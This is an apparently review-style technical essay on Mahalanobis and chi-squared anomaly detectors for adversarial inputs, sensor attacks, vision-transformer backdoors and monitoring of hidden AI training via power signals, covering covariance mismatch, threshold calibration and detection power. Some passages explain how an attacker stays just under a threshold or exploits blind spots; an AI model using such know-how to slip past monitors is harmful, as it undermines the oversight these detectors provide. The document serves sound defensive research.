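After the features are rescaled so that the shared variance is 1 in every direction, *u*ᵀ*Au* is the relative difference between a class's variance and the shared variance along a direction *u* of length 1. The deviation score averages (*u*ᵀ*Au*)² over all directions and then over all classes. For *d* features, the average over directions is (2 tr(*A*²) + tr(*A*)²) / (*d*(*d* + 2)). The score was 0.26 for SwinV2-B and 0.05 for ViT-augreg. If we take square roots, a class's variance typically differs from the shared variance by about 51% in SwinV2-B and 22% in ViT-augreg. With more than a thousand training images per class, sampling error would contribute only about 0.002 to the score, so even ViT-augreg violates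 the assumption of a shared covariance.

Müller and Hein tested both models on NINCO, a set of photographs of objects outside ImageNet's classes, with the threshold set so that 95% of clean ImageNet images passed. The detector missed 58.2% of the NINCO images with SwinV2-B but only 31.3% with ViT-augreg. They call these figures false-positive rates because they treat "clean" as the positive result. In attack detection, the figures correspond to miss rates at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

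In SwinV2-B, images with short feature vectors had small Mahalanobis distances whether or not they were clean. When Müller and Hein doubled the length of the NINCO images' feature vectors, the detector flagged every image, and when they halved it, the detector flagged none. It did not flag a vector of zeros either. This helps explain why the detector is known to do poorly on noise and plain-coloured images, which tend to produce short feature vectors. It missed at least a tenth of these synthetic images in 10 of 17 tests.

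The proposed remedy, Mahalanobis++, divides every feature vector by its norm before fitting and scoring. With SwinV2-B, the detector then passed all 17 synthetic tests. Across 44 models and five sets of unfamiliar images, the average miss rate fell from 42.5% to 34.9%, and the rate was lower for 41 of the models. The table gives results on NINCO for six models.

| Model | Deviation score, original | Deviation score, normalised | Missed, original | Missed, normalised |
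|---|---|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-B | 0.26 | 0.12 | 58.2% | 31.3% |
| DeiT3-B | 0.24 | 0.15 | 52.5% | 38.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2-B | 0.23 | 0.18 | 30.3% | 22.4% |
| ViT-augreg2 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 69.8% | 45.9% |
| ViT-miil | 0.12 | 0.09 | 56.2% | 35.4% |
| ViT-augreg | 0.05 | 0.05 | 31.3% | 35.7% |

Within each of the first five models, normalising lowers both the deviation score and the miss rate. But across models, the deviation score is a poor predictor of the miss rate. ConvNeXtV2-B deviates almost as much as SwinV2-B, yet the detector misses about half as many images with it. The two augreg models are the best controlled comparison because they share an architecture and a pretrained network and differ only in their final stage of training. Augreg2 is slightly more accurate as a classifier, but the detector misses more than twice as many images with it.

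Normalisation improves the Gaussian fit along individual directions, but the normalised features are still not exactly Gaussian, since they all lie on a sphere. Full normalisation is not always best. Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, divide each vector by its norm raised to a power β, so that β = 0 leaves the vector unchanged and β = 1 gives Mahalanobis++. The best β varied with the model and the data. They choose β using only clean data, from the product of two quantities: the number of directions in which neighbouring points vary, and how steeply the variance within classes falls from one principal direction to the next. Detection tended to be better in models with a lower product.

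Müller and Hein measured these miss rates on unfamiliar images, not attacks. The violations of the Gaussian model they found in clean features also matter for detecting attacks, as does the blind spot near zero, which an attacker could try to exploit. But there is no reason to expect ordinary attacks to shorten feature vectors as plain-coloured images do, so these results can't be used to estimate how much normalising would help against attacks.

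### A wrong covariance that still works

In *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020) tested the Mahalanobis detector on adversarial attacks and asked why it works even though they consider its assumption of a shared covariance implausible. A softmax classifier separates classes mainly by the direction of the feature vector, so each class stretches outwards from the origin along its own line, like a spoke.

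In a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the first nine principal components of the 512 features held about 70% of the variance and nearly everything needed for classification. A simple classifier reached 94.1% accuracy with those nine components, the same as with all 512, but only 20.5% with the other 503.

For detection, by contrast, the first nine components were less useful than the rest. When the unfamiliar images were photographs of house numbers, the Mahalanobis score had an AUC of 0.939 with all the components, 0.881 with the first nine and 0.941 with the rest. Euclidean distance, which gives low-variance directions no extra weight, had an AUC of 0.893. A single Gaussian fitted to all the training data, regardless of class, had the same AUC as the original score, 0.939.

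Crude variance estimates are good enough as long as unusual inputs move in directions where clean inputs vary little. The squared distance divides each squared movement by the variance in that direction, so small movements in these directions can add a lot. Suppose clean features have a variance of 9 in one direction and 0.01 in another, and an unusual input moves by 0.5 in both. The first movement adds 0.03 to the squared distance and the second adds 25. If the defender had overestimated the small variance by a factor of two, the second would still add 12.5. Kamoi and Kobayashi found that images of house numbers and FGSM attacks both vary more than clean images, even in the low-variance components.

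They then compared the scores on attacks, using Lee and colleagues' full detector, which has several layers and learned weights. On ResNet, all versions detected FGSM and its iterated form, BIM, with AUCs of at least 0.96. The table gives the AUCs for two harder attacks on ResNet, with the weights learned from the attack being tested.

| Surrogate | CIFAR-10, DeepFool | CIFAR-10, Carlini–Wagner | CIFAR-100, DeepFool | CIFAR-100, Carlini–Wagner |
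|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Gaussian per class, shared covariance | 0.914 | 0.959 | 0.853 | 0.920 |
| Single Gaussian | 0.910 | 0.958 | 0.735 | 0.904 |
| Single Gaussian, without the first nine components | 0.909 | 0.953 | 0.735 | 0.902 |

With ten classes, discarding the classes and the nine largest components barely affects the detector's performance. With a hundred classes, discarding them lowers performance against DeepFool by 12 points, perhaps because that attack stops near a class boundary and the single Gaussian does not represent where the classes are. Kamoi and Kobayashi's explanation therefore accounts for much of the detector's success against attacks, but not all of it.

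It also requires the detector to stay sensitive in low-variance directions. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) studies networks trained on a single kind of image, whose features can collapse into a few directions. It proves that if clean and unfamiliar inputs differ mainly in directions where the variance is tiny, their nearest-neighbour distances have almost the same distribution. It then argues that the Mahalanobis distance also fails in this case once the defender applies shrinkage. In a direction with a clean variance of 0.0001, a movement of 0.1 adds 100 to the squared distance without shrinkage, but only about 1 with a shrinkage constant of 0.01. Kamoi and Kobayashi found such low-variance directions the most useful.

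### When a correct Gaussian hides the signal

In *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) found nearly the reverse for unfamiliar inputs that closely resemble clean ones, such as CIFAR-10 images shown to a network trained on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-10 images lay further out than clean ones in the 120 directions with the most variance, and about equally far out in the rest. The AUC was 0.75 with all directions, rose to 0.80 with only the top 76, and fell when they removed the top ones.

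Features that an attack does not shift can make it harder to detect, even when the Gaussian model is exactly right. Suppose that a detector uses 100 independent features, each Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and that an attack shifts one of them by 3 standard deviations. A defender who tests only that feature at a 5% false-alarm rate flags values beyond ±1.96 and catches the attack 85% of the time. If the defender instead adds up the squares of all 100 features, the sum for clean inputs follows a chi-squared distribution with mean 100 and standard deviation 14, and 5% of clean inputs exceed 124.3. The attack raises the average sum by only 9, so this pooled test catches it about 16% of the time. The attack would have to shift the feature by about 6.7 standard deviations for the pooled test to catch it 85% of the time.

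The surrogate is correct in this example, so the loss comes from testing 100 directions when the attack uses only one, rather than from mismatch. If the attack instead shifts every feature by half a standard deviation, a test of one feature detects it 8% of the time and the pooled test about 50%. Pooling therefore makes it easier to detect changes spread over many features, but harder to detect concentrated ones.

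Ren and colleagues ran a similar simulation with two classes and 1,024 Gaussian features, only the first of which distinguished the classes. The unfamiliar inputs lay 8 standard deviations from the nearest class mean in that feature, but the AUC was only 0.83. By the same arithmetic as before, the shift adds 64 to a sum whose standard deviation is about 45.

Their remedy is the relative Mahalanobis score. It fits one more Gaussian to all the training data without regard to class, and subtracts the squared distance *d*₀(*x*) to this background from the squared distance *d*ₖ(*x*) to each class:

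*s*(*x*) = minₖ [*d*ₖ(*x*) − *d*₀(*x*)]

A feature that looks the same in every class contributes almost equally to both distances and cancels. In the simulation the AUC rose to 1, and for CIFAR-10 images shown to the CIFAR-100 network it rose from 0.75 to 0.81.

The cancellation can also remove useful information. If the shift of 8 standard deviations is in one of the 1,023 other features, it adds 64 to both distances and leaves the relative score unchanged. Many of the changes that Kamoi and Kobayashi found useful are in directions of this kind. Müller and Hein's results for a 50-layer ResNet fit this account. The relative score cut the miss rate from 75.5% to 64.6% on unfamiliar images that resemble ImageNet, but raised it from 32.2% to 61.2% on images that are easier to tell apart from ImageNet.

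How much uninformative features matter also depends on training. Before a vision transformer was fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, the ordinary score had an AUC of 0.67 and the relative score had 0.80. After fine-tuning, the AUCs were 0.94 and 0.93. Ren and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning removes most of the uninformative features. But better classification does not guarantee this. In a network that classified bacterial DNA, the ordinary score's AUC fell from 0.66 to 0.53 during training while test accuracy rose from 82% to 86%.

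Janiak and colleagues compared many pretrained image models and found that some needed only a few high-variance directions to reach their best detection, others needed most of the directions, and one vision transformer did best using mainly the low-variance ones. Kamoi and Kobayashi's disagreement with Ren and colleagues therefore seems to come from differences in the models and unusual inputs they used, and neither result holds for all detectors.

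Dilution also affects the detection of real attacks. *When Not to Classify* tested an attack on handwritten digits that makes large changes to a few pixels. A detector that modelled all of a layer's features jointly had an AUC of 0.94. One that modelled every pair of features separately and summed the results had an AUC of 0.99. The second detector also gave more weight to pairs with a strong influence on the next layer, so the gain may not come entirely from avoiding dilution.

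### When the clean inputs change

A surrogate can fit the training data well and still be wrong for later inputs. *When Not to Classify* examined a "mismatch" case, in which the defender trains the classifier and fits the surrogate on clean digits, but some of the unattacked test images contain random noise. The noise had the same mean and variance as the changes made by the FGSM attack, so a detector could not separate the two by size alone.

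The paper compared two detectors that used the same kind of surrogate, a kernel density, which places a small Gaussian on each training example. The baseline flags an image if its features are improbable under the class that the network predicts. The proposed detector starts from the idea that an attacked image should be too improbable under the predicted class and too probable under its original class. It takes the densities of the predicted class and the most likely alternative, scales them to add up to 1, and measures how far they diverge from the probabilities that the network gives the same two classes. The AUCs were as follows:

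| Unattacked test images | Surrogate fitted to | Baseline | Proposed detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean images | 0.975 | 0.970 |
| Noisy | Noisy images | 0.875 | 0.905 |
| Clean and noisy | Clean images | 0.783 | 0.920 |

The last row understates how much noise hurts detection, because its test set also includes the original clean images. If there were as many clean images as noisy ones, and the attacked images were the same as in the first row, the last row's AUC is the average of the AUCs for clean and noisy images. That implies an AUC on noisy images alone of about 0.59 for the baseline, which could barely tell noise from an attack, and 0.87 for the proposed detector. Fitting the surrogate to noisy images restored much of the baseline's performance, bringing its AUC to 0.875, although that experiment also used a retrained classifier and new attacks.

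The proposed detector probably held up better because it depends on the ratio of two densities. If noise makes an image ten times less probable under both classes, the baseline score changes but the ratio does not. The relative Mahalanobis score also relies on a density ratio. Errors that change both densities by the same factor don't affect either score, so neither score can detect attacks that do the same.

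### Which departures change the ranking?

Heavy tails do not necessarily change the ranking of inputs, as in the earlier example of a single Laplace feature. With many features, the ranking also stays the same if the density of a class falls steadily as the Mahalanobis distance grows, as it does for the heavy-tailed multivariate *t* distribution.

The variation in norms that Müller and Hein found is more harmful because it stretches each class along the line from the origin through its mean, and these lines differ between classes. Suppose two classes have means (10, 0) and (0, 10), and each has a standard deviation of 2 along its own line and 0.5 across it. Averaging their covariances gives a shared covariance with a standard deviation of 1.46 in both directions. If an attacker moves an image from the first class's mean by 2 towards the second class, to (10, 2), it is 4 standard deviations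 from its class mean by the class's own covariance but only 1.4 by the shared one. The surrogate therefore most understates distance in the direction that leads from one class to another. Dividing each feature vector by its norm removes the variation along the lines, and the same image is then more than 5 standard deviations from its class mean by the shared covariance.

A difference in spread between classes also disturbs the ranking. Suppose that two equally common classes, far apart on a single feature, have standard deviations of 0.5 and 1.5. For an overall false-alarm rate of 5%, the detector must flag inputs more than about 2.47 from the nearest mean. This flags 10% of clean inputs in the wide class and practically none in the narrow one, where an attacked input can lie 4 standard deviations from the mean and still pass. Müller and Hein saw signs of this in SwinV2-B. When the detector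 flagged 5% of clean ImageNet images, the flagged images came from 634 of the 1,000 classes, and from 728 after normalising. If false alarms were equally likely in every class, about 923 classes would have had at least one flagged image, given 50 test images per class.

These errors do less harm when the attack also disturbs directions in which every class has little variance, as in Kamoi and Kobayashi's experiments. They matter most when the attack changes only the features that separate the classes, because the shared covariance fits worst there. Departures from the Gaussian model do the most damage when the fitted model assigns high density to regions with no clean data, as in the earlier example of one Gaussian fitted to two clusters.

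## What happens to false alarms when the threshold comes from the wrong distribution?

A threshold calculated from a Gaussian can flag too many clean inputs even when the score ranks them correctly, as the earlier example of a single Laplace feature showed. The size of the error depends on the shape of the tails and the intended false-alarm rate, and the error is worst at the low rates needed when attacks are rare.

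### Chi-squared and three-sigma thresholds

For *p* Gaussian features, the squared Mahalanobis distance follows a chi-squared distribution with *p* degrees of freedom, which has mean *p* and variance 2*p*. With two features, a clean input's squared distance exceeds the threshold *t* with probability exp(−*t*/2), so a defender who wants a false-alarm rate *A* sets *t* = −2 ln *A*.

Control engineers apply the same test to sensor readings, and *Filtering Approaches for Dealing with Noise in Anomaly Detection* (Hashemi, Verdugo German and colleagues, 2019) describes it as one of the most widely used. *Attack Detection using Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) applies it to newer forecasting models. It takes its threshold from the chi-squared formula, which it justifies by treating the prediction error as approximately Gaussian.

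The cruder three-sigma rule puts the threshold three standard deviations above the mean, both computed from the scores of some clean examples. Only 0.135% of Gaussian values lie above that point, but the score may not be Gaussian even when the features are. With two Gaussian features, the squared distance has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, so the threshold is 8. About 1.8% of clean inputs exceed it, nearly 14 times the intended share. For a score of unknown shape, a one-sided version of Chebyshev's inequality guarantees only that the rate is at most 1/(1 + 3²), or 10%.

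### An example with heavy tails

Suppose that two features follow a Student's t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom, which has a single peak like the Gaussian but heavier tails. We can generate such features by drawing a Gaussian vector with the required covariance and multiplying it by √(3/*G*), where *G* is an independent chi-squared variable with 5 degrees of freedom, drawn again for each input. The factor stretches or shrinks both features together, much as the length of real feature vectors varies in Müller and Hein's measurements. Because 3/*G* averages 1, the covariance stays the same. A defender who fits a Gaussian to enough of these data gets the mean and covariance right and only the shape wrong.

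For a given *G*, the squared distance is 3/*G* times a chi-squared variable with 2 degrees of freedom, so it exceeds *t* with probability exp(−*tG*/6). Averaging over *G* gives the false-alarm rate:

P(*s* > *t*) = (1 + *t*/3)^(−5/2)

The table compares this with the rate the defender intended.

| Intended rate | Chi-squared threshold | Actual rate | Threshold that would give the intended rate |
|---|---|---|---|
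| 5% | 5.99 | 6.4% | 6.94 |
| 1% | 9.21 | 3.0% | 15.9 |
| 0.1% | 13.8 | 1.3% | 44.5 |
| 0.01% | 18.4 | 0.73% | 116 |

The actual false-alarm rate is 1.3 times the intended rate in the first row and 73 times in the last. As the threshold rises, the Gaussian probability falls exponentially, while the Student's t probability falls only as a power of the threshold. At an intended rate of 0.01%, a system that receives a million clean queries a day would produce about 7,300 false alarms instead of 100.

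A check at a higher false-alarm rate can miss the problem. At an intended rate of 5%, 1,000 clean inputs would produce about 64 alarms instead of 50, a difference of only two standard deviations. Above an intended rate of about 9%, there are fewer false alarms than intended, and a defender who aims for 20% gets 16%. The error also depends on the number of features. With 50 features and the same kind of stretching, a threshold intended for 5% flags about 18% of clean inputs.

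The defender can bring the actual false alarm rate back to 0.1% by raising the threshold from 13.8 to 44.5, but an attacked input can then lie up to 6.7 standard deviations from the mean without raising an alarm, compared with 3.7 before. These distances are the square roots of the thresholds, because the score is a squared distance.

### Heavy-tailed noise in a control system

In a control system, the detector compares each sensor reading with a prediction, usually from a Kalman filter, which combines a model of the system with past readings. The score is the squared Mahalanobis distance of the residual, the difference between the reading and the prediction. In *Distributionally Robust Tuning of Anomaly Detectors in Cyber-Physical Systems with Stealthy Attacks*, Renganathan, Hashemi and colleagues (2019) simulated a system with two sensors and set the chi-squared threshold for a false-alarm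 rate of 5%. The detector flagged 5% of 100,000 trials when the noise was Gaussian, but 29.81% when the noise followed a Student's t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom.

That is much more than heavy tails alone would explain, since the same threshold gives a false alarm rate of 6.4% in the two-feature example. The residual also combines noise from many time steps, which should bring its distribution closer to a Gaussian and the rate closer to 5%.

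One possible cause is that the noise had a larger covariance than the detector assumed. Software for the Student's t distribution often takes a scale matrix as input, and with 5 degrees of freedom the covariance is 5/3 times that matrix. If the intended covariance were entered as the scale matrix, the formula would give a false-alarm rate of 14%. A rate of 29.8% would require a covariance about 3.2 times as large as assumed. Renganathan and colleagues state that the noise had the same covariances in both simulations, so the cause remains unclear, but 29.81% is not a safe estimate of the effect of heavy tails alone.

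An error in the covariance can have an effect this large. If the features are exactly Gaussian but every variance is twice what the defender assumed, a threshold meant to flag 5% of clean inputs flags 22% of them.

*Topology-Transferable Detection of Deep-Learning False Data Injection Attacks Through Residual-Energy Separation* (2026) tested a detector of falsified meter readings on a simulated power network under different kinds of noise. It set the detector's thresholds from quantiles of the data instead of a chi-squared table, and measured performance by the F1 score, which combines the share of attacks detected with the share of alarms that are real attacks. The F1 score was between 0.954 and 0.979 for three kinds of independent non-Gaussian noise, including a Student's t with only 3 degrees of freedom. It fell to about 0.64 for Gaussian noise that was correlated between meters, because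 the detector used a covariance matrix with no correlation between meters. The wrong covariance therefore did more harm than the wrong distribution shape, though the F1 score does not show how much of that harm came from false alarms and how much from missed attacks.

### A threshold for every shape

Renganathan and colleagues propose a threshold that keeps the false-alarm rate at or below *A* for every noise distribution with the right mean and covariance. A short argument gives it. If the residual *r* has mean zero and covariance *S*, the average score is

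E[*r*ᵀ*S*⁻¹*r*] = tr(*S*⁻¹E[*rr*ᵀ]) = tr(*I*) = *p*

The score is never negative, so by Markov's inequality the probability that it reaches *t* is at most *p*/*t*. Setting this bound equal to *A* gives *t* = *p*/*A*. For two sensors and a false alarm rate of 5%, the threshold is 40 instead of 5.99.

No lower threshold works for every distribution. The residual could be zero 95% of the time and have a squared distance of 40 the other 5%, which still averages 2. A threshold just below 40 would then be exceeded 5% of the time, and a slightly different distribution would exceed it more often. Real noise is rarely distributed this way, so the threshold is usually much too cautious. In the simulations, it produced no false alarms with Gaussian noise and a rate of 0.83% with Student's t noise.

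By the same inequality, no distribution with the assumed mean and covariance can produce more than 2/5.99, or about 33%, false alarms at a threshold of 5.99. The reported 29.81% is therefore possible in principle, but it is close to this limit, and Student's t noise does not come close to it. The guarantee also fails if the assumed covariance is wrong. If the true covariance were three times the assumed one, the threshold of 40 would guarantee only a false alarm rate of at most 15%.

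The safe threshold helps the attacker. Renganathan and colleagues consider an attacker who knows the system completely and can rewrite every sensor reading. Such an attacker can choose the residual directly and keep the score just below the threshold *t*, so the detector never raises an alarm. The residual can then be as large as √*t* standard deviations. If two independent sensors each normally have a residual with a standard deviation of 1 °C, the attacker can hold one residual at 2.4 °C under the chi-squared threshold and at 6.3 °C under the safe one.

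The distance an attacker can go without triggering an alarm rises quickly as the target false-alarm rate falls. For a rate of 0.1%, the safe threshold is 2,000, and the attacker can reach 45 standard deviations instead of 3.7. Renganathan and colleagues also bounded the set of states into which such an attacker could drive the system, and found that the size of the bound grew roughly in inverse proportion to the target rate.

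Too many false alarms also help an attacker. Hashemi and colleagues describe a hidden attack that raises alarms only as often as clean data do. Whenever it raises one, the attacker can change the data by any amount, so a higher false alarm rate allows more of these large changes.

### Using more information about the noise

A defender who knows more about the noise can use a lower threshold. In a follow-up, Renganathan, Hashemi and colleagues (2020), in *Higher-Order Moment-Based Anomaly Detection*, add further moments of the score, which are the averages of its powers. If the score has mean *m* and standard deviation σ, the safe threshold becomes

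*t* = *m* + σ√((1 − *A*)/*A*)

For a false alarm rate of 5%, this threshold is about 4.4 standard deviations above the mean. With four moments there is no such simple formula, so an optimisation program finds the threshold. The table shows the results for two sensors with a target rate of 5%.

| Moments used | Threshold, Gaussian noise | False alarms | Threshold, Laplace noise | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
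| 1 | 40 | 0% | 39.8 | 0% |
| 2 | 10.8 | 0.45% | 17.2 | 0.9% |
| 4 | 9.1 | 1% | 16.5 | 1% |

The second moment accounts for most of the improvement. With Gaussian noise, it cuts the largest change that raises no alarm from 6.3 to 3.3 standard deviations.

The method requires finite moments, which very heavy-tailed distributions can lack. In the Student's t example, the score has a variance of 20 instead of the Gaussian 4, which gives a two-moment threshold of 21.5, but the score's third and fourth moments are infinite. A defender could still compute sample averages for them, but those averages would depend on a few extreme values and would not converge as the sample grew. Renganathan and colleagues also treat the moments as known exactly, so the guarantee does not cover estimation error.

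If the noise has a hard limit, the defender can choose a threshold that clean data never exceed. *Peak Bounds for the Estimation Error under Sensor Attacks* (2026) examines this case in 1,000 randomly generated systems. The bound on the damage an attacker can do falls linearly with the threshold, and in many of the systems the defender could lower the threshold by a quarter without a significant rise in false alarms. A worst-case threshold can therefore raise the bound on damage while preventing few false alarms.

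Another approach is to fit a more flexible distribution to the noise. In *Generalized chi-squared detector for LTI systems with non-Gaussian noise*, Hashemi and Ruths (2019) model the noise as a Gaussian mixture and derive the residual's distribution from it. The residual adds up noise from many past steps, and the noise at each step could have come from any component, so the residual also follows a mixture, with one component for every possible sequence of noise components. The false-alarm rate is the weighted average of each residual component's probability of producing a score above the threshold.

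Six noise components over ten time steps give 6¹⁰ sequences, or about 60 million, but Hashemi and Ruths merged those with similar means and variances and kept 282. For a single sensor and a threshold of 0.75, the mixture predicted a false-alarm rate of 47.8%, and a simulation gave 48.4%. The chi-squared formula would have predicted 38.6%.

This example tests the method in the middle of the distribution, where data are plentiful. A practical threshold would lie in the tail, where a finite sample has few points for fitting the mixture. Beyond its outermost components, the mixture's density falls as fast as a Gaussian's, so for Student's t noise it must underestimate the false-alarm rate when the threshold is far enough out.

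### Taking the smallest or largest of several scores

The chi-squared formula describes the distance to a single mean, but many detectors use the smallest of several distances. *A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2021) looks for abnormal screens shown to programs that play Atari games. It reduces the features to 50 and fits a Gaussian for each action the program can take. It then flags a screen if the smallest squared distance to any action's mean exceeds the chi-squared cutoff for a 5% false alarm rate.

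Their proof shows that the distance to the correct mean follows a chi-squared distribution, and then uses the same distribution for the smallest distance. This is accurate only if the classes are so far apart that the nearest mean is nearly always the correct one. For example, with a single feature and two classes with means 0 and 2 and standard deviations of 1, the detector passes everything between −1.96 and 3.96. Each class then produces false alarms on one side only, so the rate is 2.5% instead of 5%.

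Half of the screens in each test were normal, so the published accuracies put limits on the real false-alarm rates. On the game FishingDerby, the ordinary detector classified 99.8% of screens correctly in one test, so it flagged at most 0.4% of the normal ones. On Asterix, a version that used the minimum covariance determinant classified only 46.4% correctly in one test, so it flagged at least 7.2% of the normal ones, even if it missed every abnormal one. This version estimates covariance from the core of the data, which can make the covariance too small and the distances too large.

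Taking the largest of several scores raises the false-alarm rate. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) searches a power signal for a regular pulse by testing many frequencies. A formula gives the distribution of the test statistic at one frequency, and the Bonferroni correction divides the permitted false-alarm rate among the frequencies. The actual rate was still 3.6 to 6 times the intended one. The statistic varied more finely with frequency than the correction assumed, so high values were more likely to occur by chance. The paper sets its thresholds from data instead.

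### Calibration data from the wrong source

A defender who checks that clean scores are nearly Gaussian may still get the false-alarm rate wrong. *DetectViT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides an example. Its detector looks for backdoors, hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a model and later activates with a trigger in the input. A vision transformer processes an image with several attention heads, each weighting the parts of the image differently. The detector's first score is high when the heads all concentrate on the same region, as they do on some triggers. Its second score is high when some heads focus much more narrowly than others. The detector flags an image if either score exceeds its threshold.

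Huang and colleagues set the thresholds by the three-sigma rule, using the means and standard deviations of scores on 128 images from iNaturalist, a collection of nature photographs unrelated to the test images. They state that the rule keeps the probability of a false alarm below 0.15%. They check the Gaussian assumption with the Shapiro–Wilk statistic and by counting how many clean test scores lie more than three standard deviations above or below their own mean. They also try a threshold that doesn't assume a particular distribution, the 99th percentile of the scores of the 128 images. The table gives their results for models with four different backdoors.

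| Backdoor | Shapiro–Wilk *W* | Clean scores beyond three standard deviations | False alarms, three-sigma rule | False alarms, 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadViT | 0.989 | 0.21% | 1.58% | 4.29% |
| TrojViT | 0.918 | 0.91% | 5.94% | 5.14% |
| BadCLIP | 0.997 | 0.39% | 0.17% | 0.52% |
| BadVision | 0.997 | 0.32% | 3.00% | 6.32% |

With the three-sigma rule, the detector catches between 90.8% and 100% of triggered images. But its false-alarm rate is above 0.15% for all four models, and for TrojViT it is about 40 times that.

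The shape of the score distribution explains little of this. For BadVision, only the second score raised any false alarms. A three-sigma threshold based on the clean test images would have flagged at most 0.32% of them, but the threshold based on nature photographs flagged 3.00%. The two sets of images have different typical scores, and testing whether the test images' scores are Gaussian cannot reveal that difference.

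The percentile threshold has the same weakness. It should flag about 1% of clean images on each score, or at most about 2% on either score, but it flagged more than 4% for three of the four models. With only 128 images, the threshold also depends on the two or three highest scores. The three-sigma rule should raise fewer false alarms, because its target rate is 0.135%, compared with 1% for the percentile threshold. Huang and colleagues nevertheless take its lower false-alarm rate on three models as support for using it.

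The false-alarm rate varied widely with the source of the calibration images. For BadCLIP, it was 0.17% with nature photographs and 8.52% with food photographs. For BadVision, it ranged from 0.16% to 5.84% across seven sources. Power varied much less, so the method's claimed robustness to the choice of source holds for detecting triggers but not for false alarms.

Clean data can also drift away from a calibration set that came from the right source. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, looked for signs of hidden AI training in electricity readings. A standard test compares each hour's signal with the long-run average at every frequency and takes its threshold from the chi-squared distribution. For one site, the formula predicted 0.12 false-alarm hours in 120, but the test produced between 37 and 110, depending on the settings. False alarms were about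 as frequent in the hours used to compute the average. The formula assumes that background noise has the same spectrum every hour, but the spectrum changed from hour to hour.

Thresholds set from data did not immediately solve the problem. Parshall first chose them using 39 hours of readings, and they raised false alarms in 41 to 121 of 202 new hours. A later test used separate weeks to learn the background, set the threshold and measure false alarms. Of 34 combinations of meter and settings, 21 came within a factor of two of the expected 13.9 false alarms, but 8 produced 31 to 178.

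Even when the clean data are stable, which conformal thresholds also require, confirming a very low false-alarm rate takes a large sample. Parshall notes that observing no false alarms in 336 hours shows only that the hourly rate is below about 0.9%, at 95% confidence. By the same calculation, showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 hours, or roughly four months, of clean readings without a false alarm.

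## How much detection power is lost when the score is built on the wrong distribution?

A defender with enough clean data from the right source can correct any of the thresholds in the previous section, but changing the threshold cannot fix a score built on the wrong distribution. To isolate the detection power lost to such a score, suppose the defender always sets the threshold so that exactly 5% of clean inputs exceed it.

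### The best possible score

Suppose clean inputs have density *p*₀, attacked inputs have density *p*₁, and the defender knows both. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no test with the same false-alarm rate has more power than one that flags *x* when the likelihood ratio *p*₁(*x*)/*p*₀(*x*) exceeds a threshold. This is because flagging a small region of inputs raises the false-alarm rate in proportion to *p*₀ and the detection rate in proportion to *p*₁. The defender therefore catches the most attacks by flagging the regions with the highest ratio first, until the false-alarm rate reaches its limit. If many inputs tie at the threshold, the test flags a random share of them.

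The likelihood ratio requires two distributions, but a detector that models only clean data has only one. If it flags inputs where *p*₀ is low, it is in effect running a likelihood-ratio test that assumes the attack spreads inputs evenly over the feature space. The score can therefore use the wrong distribution for the clean data, the attack, or both.

### Averaging features or counting signs

Suppose an input has 100 independent features, each with mean 0 and variance 1 in clean data, and an attack adds 0.25 to every one. The defender knows the direction of the shift. If the features are Gaussian, the log of the likelihood ratio for one feature is

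ln *p*₁(*x*)/*p*₀(*x*) = 0.25*x* − 0.031

The sum over all the features depends only on their average, so the best test flags inputs with a high average. The clean average has a standard deviation of 0.1, which puts the threshold at 0.164. The attack raises the expected average to 0.25, and the test detects it 80% of the time.

If the features instead follow a Laplace distribution with the same variance, the log ratio is

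ln *p*₁(*x*)/*p*₀(*x*) = √2 (|*x*| − |*x* − 0.25|)

This equals −0.35 for every value below 0 and +0.35 for every value above 0.25, and rises linearly in between. An extreme value therefore counts no more than a moderate one. Counting the positive features gives almost the same score and is simpler. The table shows the power of all three scores at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

| Score | Gaussian features | Laplace features |
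|---|---|---|
| Average | 80% | 80% |
| Number of positive features | 63% | 92% |
| Likelihood ratio for Laplace features | 66% | 96% |

The average performs equally well on Gaussian and Laplace data because the average of 100 independent features is close to Gaussian in both cases. A defender who wrongly assumes Gaussian features still catches the expected 80% of attacks, but the best test would catch 96%. A defender who wrongly assumes Laplace features expects to catch 96% but catches only 66%.

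A wrong assumption about the attack can reduce detection power far more. The squared Mahalanobis distance, which here is the sum of the squared features, catches this attack only 12% of the time on Gaussian features, even though its model of the clean data is exactly right, because it does not use the fact that all the features move in the same direction. If the attacker subtracts 0.25 instead of adding it, the average almost never raises an alarm. All these figures assume a fixed shift, not one chosen after seeing the data.

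### Why Laplace data reveal a shift more easily

Fisher information measures how much each observation reveals about a small shift. For a density *f*, it is

*J* = ∫ *f*′(*x*)² / *f*(*x*) d*x*

With a variance of 1, *J* is 1 for a Gaussian distribution and 2 for a Laplace distribution, whose sharp peak makes small shifts easier to detect. When *n* features each shift by a small amount δ, the best test at a 5% false-alarm rate has a power of about Φ(δ√(*nJ*) − 1.645), where Φ is the standard Gaussian distribution function. In the example, this formula gives 80% for Gaussian features and 97% for Laplace features, for which the exact power is 96%.

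Any other score uses only part of this information. For small shifts, that part is the squared correlation, on clean data, between the score's value for one feature and the best score's value. The best value is proportional to *x* for Gaussian features and to the sign of *x* for Laplace features. The correlation between *x* and its sign is 0.80 on Gaussian data and 0.71 on Laplace data, so the sign score uses 64% of the information in Gaussian features, and the score proportional to *x* uses 50% of the information in Laplace features. Counting signs in 100 Gaussian features is about as powerful as averaging 64 of them. Stanford's *Asymptotic testing* derives the same comparison from how fast each test's power rises with the shift.

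These shares hold only for very small shifts. With a shift of 0.25 in Laplace features, the sign count needs about 68 features to match the detection power of the average over 100 features, instead of the 50 it needs when the shift is very small. For Gaussian data, *Power Functions of the Sign Test and Power Efficiency for Normal Alternatives* (Dixon, 1953) shows that the sign test becomes less efficient relative to the t-test, which uses the average, as the shift or the sample grows.

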